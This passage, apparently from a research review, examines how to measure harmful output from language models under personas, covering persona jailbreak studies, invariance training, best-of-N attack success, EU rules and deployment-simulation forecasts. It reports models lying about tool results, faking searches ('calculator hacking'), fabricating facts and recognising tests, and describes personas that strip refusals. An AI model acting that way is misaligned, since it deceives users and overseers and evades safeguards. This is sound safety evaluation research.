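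Other personas can cause harm without an added attack. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts for 25 personality profiles, many of them deliberately extreme, and sent about 380 harmful requests to four open models. Averaged over the personas, the models gave unsafe answers 17% to 32% of the time. On each model, at least one persona had a rate between 41% and 53%. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 17% with a persona and 3.3% without one. Park and colleagues had measured 0% on the same model, but the two studies used different personas, requests and judges, any of which could explain the gap.

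The personas also ranked similarly on all four models, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.96 (identical rankings would give 1). This strengthens the worry about copying, because a persona that works on one model will probably work on others, perhaps including the next version of the same model. The similarity also lets an evaluator start a new search from the worst personas of the last one, though the results for Park and colleagues' role prompts suggest that this works less well when an attack is involved.

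Most of these tests look only at the model's first answer. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of long conversations, found that at the start of a conversation, models with a persona followed more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than models without a persona. As the conversation went on, their refusals of harmful requests moved towards those of the models without a persona. A rate measured from a single exchange could therefore overstate the harm from a companion that people talk to for hours.

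### Persona invariance

Some researchers want to remove the problem by making the model equally safe under every persona. Li, Wen and colleagues define this goal, persona invariance, to mean that for any harmful request, the model should be about as likely to respond safely under any persona as under none. The persona can still change the model's style, so the retired smuggler can refuse in character, but she should refuse the same requests as the plain assistant.

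If invariance held exactly, the average and the maximum would be equal for a fixed mix of requests. Write m(q) for the share of requests that are q, and h(s, q) for the probability of a harmful response to q under persona s. Then

r(s) = Σ m(q) h(s, q)

If, for each request q, h(s, q) is the same for every persona, then r(s) also has the same value, r₀, for every persona. The traffic weights add up to 1, so A = Σ w(s) r₀ = r₀, and M, the highest rate, is also r₀. An evaluator could then measure one persona and know the rate for all of them. h(s, q) must be the same across personas on harmless requests too, because a model can respond harmfully to those. The rates could still differ in deployment if the smuggler's users ask for more dangerous things than the tutor's.

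A model can also be invariant without being safe. If it answered every dangerous request under every persona, A and M would be equal and both would be terrible.

Full invariance might not be desirable. A tutor for ninth-graders should probably refuse some questions about drug doses that a tool for nurses should answer. Invariance makes more sense for responses that would be harmful in any product, such as instructions for a weapon. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) makes a similar distinction for answer quality, where a role may change the knowledge, function and style of a response but should not change its basic reliability.

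*Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) applies the goal to harmless requests too, so a persona shouldn't cause needless refusals either. Cao measures departures from this goal in two ways. Trait-induced deviation is the average absolute change in the refusal rate when the system prompt assigns a trait. Trait-induced flip rate is the share of individual decisions that change. The flip rate can be high even when the deviation is zero, because a trait might cause the model to refuse ten requests it would otherwise accept and accept ten it would otherwise refuse.

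Cao then trained three small open models to keep their internal response to a request close to what it would be without the trait. On harmful requests, the flip rate fell from 12.4% to 5.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 9.1% to 4.0% for Qwen3.5-4B, and from 18.1% to 4.7% for Gemma-4-E2B. The refusal rate for harmful requests rose by 3.5 to 14.8 percentage points, while the rate for harmless requests changed by at most 1.5 points.

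These measures are averages over a fixed library of 15 traits, with no search for worse ones, and averaging can hide the persona that a worst-case evaluator wants to find. After training, the deviation for Gemma-4-E2B on harmful requests was 2.2 points. Every trait could be moving the refusal rate by about 2 points, or one trait could be moving it by about 30 while the others have no effect.

### Training the failures away

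A search also gives developers examples to train on. Li, Wen and colleagues selected 100 of the personas that their search had found, all of which had obtained harmful answers to at least 60% of requests. They then trained the two models with a loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) made of three parts:

loss = preference loss + 0.1 × supervised loss + invariance loss

The preference loss teaches the model to favour a safe response over a harmful one. Half of its 20,000 examples used the personas from the search. The supervised loss uses ordinary tasks and harmless requests to keep the model useful. The invariance loss is

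E[ D_KL( π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q) ) ]

where π(· | q) is the model's distribution over responses to request q without a persona, π(· | p, q) is the distribution with persona p, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. E is the average over personas and requests. During training, the distribution without a persona serves as a fixed target, so the model learns to answer under a persona as it would without one. This is only helpful if it behaves well without one.

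They tested the result on personas the models had not seen in training, taken from a different search against a third model, Qwen3-Max. The attack success figures below are averages over seven sets of harmful requests.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success under unseen personas | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.4% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 17.9% |
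| Average accuracy on general tests | 65.0% | 62.9% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| Role-play: consistency of character | 2.83 | 2.82 | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| Role-play: quality of conversation | 3.65 | 3.63 | 3.46 | 3.43 |
| Role-play: appeal of the character | 3.05 | 3.05 | 2.86 | 2.82 |

Attack success fell sharply, and role-play quality barely declined. The clearest drawback is that refusals of harmless requests rose by 4 to 5 points. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell mostly because its score on a test of school science questions dropped from 66.9% to 59.3%. Preference training alone caused nearly the same drop, so the invariance loss probably isn't the cause.

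Most of the improvement came from training on examples that included failures the search found. Without the invariance loss, attack success still fell to 9.9% and 7.2% on the two models, about 92% of the full reduction in each case. This supports searching, but it is weaker evidence that developers need to aim for invariance itself.

The trained models also did not become fully invariant to personas. On WildGuardTest, a set of 1,725 requests, the unseen personas raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 6.3% to 21.1% before training and from 1.2% to 4.9% after it. The gap shrank from about 15 points to 4, but the personas still multiplied the rate by about four, slightly more than before training.

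The 5.4% and 5.2% are also averages over the test personas, so the worst persona could have a much higher rate. The search that found these personas ran against a different model, so it didn't select them to exploit any weaknesses left after training. A new search against the trained models would be a harder test, but Li, Wen and colleagues don't report one.

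## Which quantity a release decision needs

Suppose the developer in the invented deployment has evaluated the model both ways. On average, about one response in 9,000 is harmful, but under the limit-removing personas the rate is one in 20. The developer could release the model as is, block those personas, or delay the release for more training. Which number should count for more depends on whether the harms add up and on what people do when they learn that some personas get around the model's refusals.

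### Harms that add up and harms that don't

Many chatbot harms are limited, and the total damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of incidents. If a support agent invents a refund policy, one customer loses some money, and a thousand such answers do about a thousand times as much damage. The developer will probably learn of the problem from complaints, and can then fix the model and perhaps compensate the customers. Decisions about harms like this should be based on the traffic-weighted average. A developer who looked only at the highest rate for any persona could spend months on one that hardly anyone uses.

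With the severity weighting mentioned earlier, the average becomes

H = Σ w(s) r(s) h(s)

Here h(s) is the average severity of a harmful response under persona s, on whatever scale the evaluator chooses. (It is unrelated to h(s, q), the probability in the definition of persona invariance.)

H can cover catastrophes if the evaluator gives them a large enough severity, but the result then depends almost entirely on a guess about that severity. Suppose that one in 1,000 harmful responses under the limit-removing personas gives somebody real help with a biological weapon, or one such answer every two days, and that every other harmful response has a severity of 1. If a weapon answer has a severity of 10,000, the deployment does about 6,100 units of harm a day. If it has a severity of 1 million, the total is about 501,000. Nobody knows which severity is closer to the truth, and measuring the rates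 more precisely wouldn't help.

Catastrophic harms also don't add up in the same way. A person who gets working instructions for a weapon can pass them on, so the hundredth such answer probably does much less damage than the first. What matters is closer to the probability that anybody gets one. If the expected number of weapon answers in a year is λ, and they occur independently, this probability is

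1 − e^(−λ)

One answer every two days makes λ about 182, so at least one success is practically certain, even if the developer halves the rate. To bring the probability down to 1% a year, the developer would have to cut λ by a factor of about 18,000. This requires limiting the maximum rate across personas, because such answers would have to be extremely rare under every persona that a determined person could use.

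Severe and irreversible harms can still be additive. If a companion persona encourages users to hurt themselves, each case is terrible, but ten cases are about ten times as bad as one. The right quantity is then an average that weights each case by its high severity. The argument for using the maximum is strongest when the first successful attempt could do most of the damage and the developer would have no chance to learn from it.

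Evaluators also need to calculate the maximum separately for each kind of harm. If they count all harms together, a search for the highest harmful output rate could return a persona that makes the model swear in half its answers ahead of one that makes it give weapon instructions in 1% of them. So an evaluator might report the average rate of bad financial advice and the highest rate of weapon instructions for the same model.

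### When people move to the worst persona

Even for harms that add up, the average depends on who uses which persona. The simplest way to allow for change is to suppose that a fraction a of all use comes from people who have adopted the worst persona, while everyone else carries on as before. A randomly chosen response comes from ordinary use with probability 1 − a, and is then harmful with probability A. Otherwise it comes from the worst persona, and is harmful with probability M. The expected rate is therefore

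(1 − a)A + aM

This makes A and M the two ends of one scale. The average is right if nobody changes persona, and the maximum is right if everybody moves to the worst one. In between, the two terms are equal when

a = A/(A + M)

In the invented deployment, A is 0.000111. If someone has written a persona for which M is 0.3, the two terms are equal when a is about 0.037%, or 3,700 of the 10 million responses a day. Those 3,700 responses would include about 1,110 harmful ones, as many as all the other responses combined. Halving M prevents more harm than halving A when a is above 0.037%, and less harm when a is below that.

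The break-even share is even smaller if the people who adopt the worst persona want something especially dangerous. If the harmful answers they get are 100 times as severe as those everyone else gets, the share falls to about 0.00037%, or 37 responses a day.

These shares are so small that a developer can't safely assume that a is below them, although it might be for a popular model with effective account controls. Whether past traffic can help predict a is a forecasting question. M should reflect the requests that the new users would send, which are probably more dangerous than average. A search may also miss the worst persona, so the reported M could be too low, which would make the break-even share look higher than it is.

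### Repeated attempts

Someone who wants one dangerous answer can keep asking until they get it. If every attempt succeeds with probability r and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − r)^k

At a rate of 5%, as under the limit-removing personas, 20 attempts succeed at least once 64% of the time. At 0.00001, the rate of the plain assistant, the figure is about 0.02%. An even chance takes 14 attempts at the first rate and about 69,000 at the second. A developer who suspended accounts after 20 refusals would stop nearly everyone using the plain assistant, but only about a third of those using the limit-removing personas. (Both rates include innocent requests, so someone who sent only dangerous ones would do better than this under either.)

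The 64% figure also depends on every request having the same 5% chance of success. Suppose instead that the model answers a tenth of dangerous requests half the time and always refuses the rest. The average is still 5%, but after 20 attempts at each request, only 10% of requests have succeeded. If attempts at the same request are independent, variation between requests can only lower this share, so 64% is the maximum for an average of 5%.

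Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Each request has its own success probability, drawn from the distribution, and attempts are independent once that probability is fixed. The chance that N attempts at a random request all fail is

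Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The average success rate on one attempt is α/(α + β). With α = 1 and β = 19, this is 5%, and 20 attempts succeed 51% of the time. With α = 0.1 and β = 1.9, the average is again 5%, but most requests have almost no chance of success and a few have a high one. Then 20 attempts succeed only 23% of the time, and even 1,000 attempts succeed only 48% of the time. These parameters are illustrative, but Feng and colleagues found that common attacks often have α below 1 and β below 2, as in the second case.

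They tested the model's predictions using three automated attack methods, 159 harmful requests and two target models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points. Its predictions were usually too low because it assigns a zero chance of success to any request that failed 100 times. So an evaluator can overstate the danger from persistent users by pooling all requests, or understate it by treating each request's success rate in a small sample as exact.

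Some of the successes recorded after 1,000 attempts may be judge errors, so an accurate prediction of a judge's labels isn't necessarily an accurate prediction of harm. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would report at least one success within 1,000 attempts for 63% of requests that never truly succeed. Feng and colleagues used two automated judges, and for one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests judged successful was 97.6% with one and 88.0% with the other.

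The number of attempts can also change which attack is worst. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters in a request worked less often with a single attempt than adding text written by a model trained for the purpose. By the 15th attempt the random method was ahead, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other method.

The ranking of personas could reverse in the same way. Suppose that under one persona the model answers a tenth of dangerous requests half the time and always refuses the rest, while under another it answers every dangerous request 2% of the time. An ordinary persona search would select the first, because its average rate is 5% rather than 2%. But after 20 attempts at a random request, the chance of at least one success is about 10% under the first persona and 33% under the second. If the developer is worried about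 persistent users, the search should score personas by their success rate over a realistic number of attempts.

Repeated attempts at one request may not be independent either. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sends the same prompts to models many times and treats each response as a separate trial. He calls this a practical approximation, because temporary server conditions, rate limits and other shared factors could make responses similar, which would make the usual margins of error too narrow. The way users react to refusals can also make attempts dependent. Their chance of success might rise if they rephrase the request after each refusal, or fall if they repeat it in the same conversation, because the model can see its earlier refusals.

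Broadwater found that models that scored similarly on one to three samples per prompt could have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling. He counts gibberish as well as harmful answers as failures, so his rates don't measure harmful output alone, but the finding supports testing each combination of persona and request more than once.

### The tail average

A developer may worry about concentrated harm without expecting everyone to adopt the worst persona, because the average rate of harm can be far from the rate individual users experience. In the invented deployment, someone who has one 40-response conversation a day with a companion can expect about 15 harmful responses a year, while someone who gets four responses a day from the plain assistant can expect one every 68 years.

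The tail average is the mean harmful output rate over the worst part of the traffic, set as a fraction of the total. The same measure is called conditional value at risk in finance, where it describes the average loss in the worst outcomes. To calculate it, the evaluator ranks personas from the highest rate to the lowest, takes traffic from the top until reaching the chosen fraction, and averages the rate over that traffic.

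For the worst 5% of traffic in the invented deployment, this takes in all of the limit-removing personas (0.1%) and all of the companions and characters (4.9%):

(0.001 × 0.05 + 0.049 × 0.001)/0.05 = 0.00198

This is about 18 times the overall average and a twenty-fifth of the maximum.

The tail average also has a second meaning, which makes it useful for a release decision. It is the highest average that could result from a change in traffic in which no persona's share grows more than a stated number of times. For a fraction t, write v(s) for the new share of persona s. The tail average is then

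max Σ v(s) r(s), with 0 ≤ v(s) ≤ w(s)/t and Σ v(s) = 1

When t is 5%, each share can grow up to twentyfold, because 1/t = 20. Moving traffic from a safer persona to a more dangerous one always raises the average, so the worst possible change gives the most dangerous persona its maximum share, then the next most dangerous, until the shares add up to 1. The limit-removing personas grow from 0.1% to 2%, and the companions and characters from 4.9% to 98%. The new average is 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.001, which is again 0.00198.

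The choice of t therefore expresses how large a change in traffic the developer wants to allow for.

| Worst fraction of traffic | Most that any share can grow | Tail average | Multiple of overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No growth | 0.000111 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 times | 0.0010 | 9 |
| 5% | 20 times | 0.00198 | 18 |
| 1% | 100 times | 0.0059 | 53 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 0.05 | 450 |

A twentyfold limit can be too low for a small persona, which might grow a thousandfold, from ten users to 10,000, after a popular forum post. For a large group like the companions, a twentyfold increase is implausible because it would leave almost no traffic for anything else. A developer who knows something about the likely changes could set a different limit for each persona and solve the same maximisation.

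The tail average can also be easier to estimate than the overall average. With the Neyman allocation of 20,000 draws described earlier, its relative standard error at 5% is about 21%, compared with 32% for A, because the tail excludes the two safest groups, which account for most of the uncertainty in A. This assumes the evaluator knows in advance which groups are worst. Picking them from the same noisy sample would make the estimate too high, as with the top score in a persona search.

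Broad groups cause the opposite error, making the tail average too low. In the earlier example where 2% of companion traffic was far more dangerous than the rest, the tail average at 1% would be 0.0095, compared with 0.0059 in the table.

But no choice of t helps with a persona that has no traffic, because multiplying zero by twenty still gives zero. A developer worried about new personas still has to search for them and make an assumption about a.

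### The same choice in software testing

Software engineers have long faced a similar choice. They can test a program on inputs that resemble normal use or on inputs that seem likely to make it fail. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call the first operational testing and the second debug testing. They compared the two by how often the program would fail in use after programmers fixed every failure the tests exposed.

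Their model divides a program's failures into regions, each containing the inputs that one fix would correct. Region i has a failure rate q_i, the probability that an input in normal use falls in it, and a detection rate d_i, the probability that a debug test does. A region goes on causing failures only if every test misses it, so after T tests the expected failure rate in use is

Σ q_i (1 − q_i)^T for operational testing

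Σ q_i (1 − d_i)^T for debug testing

With a single region, debug testing does better exactly when d is greater than q. If a debug test costs more, then for small rates debug testing does better when d times the number of debug tests exceeds q times the number of operational tests that the same money would buy.

We can apply this roughly to the invented deployment by treating each group of personas as one region. Harmful responses under the limit-removing personas make up 0.00005 of all traffic, so a tester who samples traffic at random needs about 60,000 responses for a 95% chance of including one. A tester who samples only those personas, where the rate is 0.05, needs about 60 responses for the same chance, but would never find the failures of the companions and characters, which do almost as much harm as those of the limit-removing personas.

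Finding many failures also doesn't guarantee a much lower failure rate. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one large failure region, with a rate of 0.01, and five small ones, with rates of 0.001 each. To bring the total failure rate down from 0.015 to 0.01 or less, the programmers must fix either the large region or all five small ones. The debug tester runs one test aimed at each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. The operational tester runs six ordinary tests.

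| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one failure | 96.9% | 8.7% |
| Expected failure rate afterwards | 0.0124 | 0.0144 |
| Chance of reaching the target | 4.1% | 5.8% |

The debug tester finds far more failures and leaves a slightly more reliable program on average. But it is less likely to reach the target, because it has only one chance to hit the large region while the operational tester has six. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, and neither tester is likely to succeed with so few tests. Still, it is a good warning against judging a persona search by the number of bad personas it finds.

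The better method can also change as testing goes on. In another of their examples, debug testing leaves a lower failure rate than operational testing after 400 tests, because it quickly finds the biggest problem. But it keeps missing the smaller ones, so the two methods are level at about 1,318 tests, and operational testing is well ahead after 10,000.

Frankl and colleagues argue that debug testing can't show how reliable a program has become, even if it removes more failures than operational testing, because the failure rate during debug testing has no necessary relation to the failure rate in use. The same applies to a persona search. If the search finds fewer dangerous personas after training than before, the model has probably improved, but the developer can't calculate from that how many harmful responses it will give a day. Operational testing can't measure extremely low failure rates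 either, because it would take an infeasible number of tests.

The comparison with software has limits. Frankl and colleagues assume that each fix removes one failure region and creates no new failures, but training a language model to refuse under one persona can change its behaviour under all of them. They also hold the failure rates in normal use fixed, which suits software better because few users look for inputs that crash it. Some people do look for personas that remove a chatbot's limits, and once they publish one, its share of use can rise. That makes debug testing more valuable for language models than these formulas imply. Frankl and colleagues also leave out severity, though they note that one could apply their results separately at each level of severity.

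### What the EU code and system cards use

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on the most serious risks, covers only the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to public mental health.

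For each risk, a company that signs the code promises to estimate the "probability and severity of harm". The company could use these estimates to calculate a severity-weighted average, but it doesn't have to, and it can give labels such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable are closer to a worst-case approach. Companies must define risk levels by what the model can do, and may also consider its tendencies and risk estimates. They must then leave a safety margin, partly in case their tests missed something the model can do or users find ways around its safeguards. When they test, they must be as good at drawing out dangerous behaviour as the people likely to misuse the model. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks.

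Ordinary use also matters under the code. The European Commission lists the number of users among possible sources of risk, and companies must test the model in the kinds of products where they expect people to use it. They must also monitor it after release and update their risk report if its use changes enough to undermine their reasons for accepting the risk. But the code doesn't require a traffic-weighted average or a maximum over personas. Its emphasis on determined misusers seems right for weapons and cyberattacks, since a few people could do enormous damage. The code gives much less guidance on how to measure a common, limited harm from companion personas.

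System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's testing, report a mix of quantities. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) says that the model responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenging requests from real use and from people trying to break it. This comparison uses difficult cases, so it isn't a traffic-weighted average, and an improvement across the set doesn't show that the worst case improved.

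The system card for Astra also includes a figure closer to an average. OpenAI simulated deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra produced roughly half as many high-severity warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the technology research firm Futurum. The tasks come from real work, but only from OpenAI's own use of a coding agent, and the test measures the agent's misbehaviour rather than harmful answers to users, so we can infer little from it about a companion app. OpenAI added a caution to the card's alignment section six days after publication, saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

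Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports how often the model responds harmlessly to single harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The refusal rate is a useful check on the harmlessness rate, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmlessness. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives the typical result that 97.84% of responses to requests that broke Anthropic's rules were harmless.

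The other 2.16% is neither A nor M, because it is an average over test requests that were all harmful. Such a figure is useful for comparing two models on the same test, which is probably its main purpose. To estimate the harm from releasing the model, a developer would also need to know how often people send such requests and how bad the answers are.

When companies release models, they give more weight to the worst case than these averages do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Futurum reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict the configurations most capable of cyberattacks to programmes that vet their users. In the formula (1 − a)A + aM, extra safeguards reduce M for the general public, and vetting reduces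 a for the more dangerous configuration.

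## Whether past traffic predicts harm after release

Before release, an evaluator can measure a new model's harmful output rates directly but must take the traffic weights from people's use of an older model, so A is a forecast. It will be wrong if the test conditions differ from the real product, or if people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts of this kind with what OpenAI's models did after release and found mixed results.

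### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation replays past ChatGPT conversations with a new model. The model sees each conversation up to a sampled user message and writes the next reply. An automated judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast.

The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, and encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine mostly cover dishonest conduct, such as making up facts or lying about what a tool returned. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

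The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, while those for GPT-5.4 were outcome-blinded, meaning the researchers fixed them before looking at the results. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. Nobody could have tuned these forecasts to the results, but OpenAI didn't have the improved set when it released the model. The researchers later corrected two errors in their comparisons, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

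The same judge labelled real conversations after release, which makes the comparison fair but hides the judge's mistakes.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Some of the results for GPT-5.4 are below, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
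| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast, whereas assuming the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method. The simulation also forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance, probably the category that matters most for companion personas, but the rate rose by a factor of two and a half.

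OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. It is this high partly because some categories are always far more common than others. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

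The registered test compared the simulation with the assumption that nothing would change. It used a logarithmic score, where p is the forecast share of replies in a category and q is the actual share:

score = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is p = q. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better than that of the old rates (one-sided p-value 0.66). The score gives more weight to common categories, and a few of them determine the result. The simulation's average would have been better than that of the old rates if fabricated facts were excluded, and worse by a much wider margin if lying about tools were excluded.

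For a traffic-weighted average, the total matters more than the separate categories. The 11 kinds of disallowed content add up to about 312 incidents per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4. The simulation's forecasts add up to about 222, which is 29% too low, and GPT-5.2's old rates add up to about 242, which is 22% too low. Each total counts a reply twice if it fits two categories. Either estimate would be close enough for many release decisions, but the simulation was less accurate than GPT-5.2's old rates.

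The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and in three of the other nine. This is partly unavoidable, since the old rate is nearly right by definition when little has changed. But developers most need to know about large changes. However, they can't choose the better method for each category in advance, because nobody knows before release which categories will change.

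### The comparison with hard prompts

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, the hard prompts from OpenAI's system cards, on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. The real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 of the 27 combinations. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts predicted it in seven.

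Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the hard prompts in that category, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four cases and the hard prompts in two. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight and the hard prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance.

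To turn the hard-prompt scores into forecasts of frequency, the researchers fitted a line for each category,

log(rate in deployment) = α log(unsafe share on hard prompts) + β

using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Three points are very few for estimating two parameters, and some of the forecasts were poor. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the hard prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, for example, so the line predicted 0.7 incidents per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4. Over all nine categories, the simulation had the better score in six. Its average score was also better, with a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. With the original forecasts from before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

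These results don't show how well a persona search would have predicted harm after release, because OpenAI chose the hard prompts from real use and kept them fixed, whereas a search chooses new prompts based on earlier results. The hard prompts also weren't built to estimate how often harm occurs, and their scores could be wrong even about whether it rose or fell. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing became less common in real use, while the share of unsafe responses to the hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

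### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay is unrealistic or because the traffic has changed. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. In that replay, the model and the users' messages match the real deployment, so any remaining difference must come from the replay itself. The total error is the product of the two parts:

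actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / replay on GPT-5.2's conversations)

The first factor on the right measures how realistic the replay is, and the second measures the effect of the change in conversations. Errors from the two can partly cancel. If the replay makes the forecast too low by a factor of three and the change in conversations makes it too high by a factor of two, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5.

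The largest errors came mostly from the replay. If the replay had been perfectly realistic, the worst forecast in any of the 20 categories would have been off by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the software serving ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they have since fixed.

This is encouraging for relying on past traffic, but it covers a short period and one product. The old conversations were from December 2025 and January 2026, and the new ones from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release in March. New uses for a model, or new ways around its refusals, might take longer than three weeks to spread.

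Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI updated its system prompts during these deployments, so changes in traffic aren't the only possible cause. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available, rather than the long history they used.

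Replay is harder for agents because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of online services. Another model, trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had all of them.

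### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Replayed real conversations may also have the advantage of not looking like tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured rate of harm will be too low. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of the records from standard tests.

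They also examined the model's written reasoning. The model reasoned about how its overseers might judge it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones and 62% of tests designed to provoke scheming. It explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 27% of the scheming tests.

A persona search could have this problem because many of its prompts are artificial. If the model recognised them as tests and refused more often than it would in deployment, the search would underestimate M. But the standard tests in this comparison were coding tasks, exam questions and alignment scenarios, and the model seems to have recognised many of them by their format. A persona prompt followed by a plausible request might look much more like real use. Recognising a test also doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour, so we can't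 use these figures to estimate how large the underestimate would be.

### The personas outside the study

Operators mostly reach OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. The main study excluded API traffic, so it left out most personas that operators write. The smuggler in an entertainment app and the airline's support agent, for example, would not have been in the sample. The study also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and it used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

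ChatGPT users can ask the model to play a character, so the sample probably contained some such personas. But Williams and colleagues report rates by type of harm, not by persona. Their forecasts could be accurate on average and still be badly wrong for the small share of conversations with an unusual persona.

The method also misses very rare harms. OpenAI says the method, in these experiments, can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In the invented deployment, one weapon answer every two days is one in 20 million responses, a hundred times rarer. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling likely failures to reach such cases, but acknowledge that this won't help if old conversations never trigger the failure.

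Old conversations can reveal some new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated review of that model's simulated replies would have caught it before release. It was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period, and it was fairly common, so this one success is weak evidence that the method would catch rarer problems.

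### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

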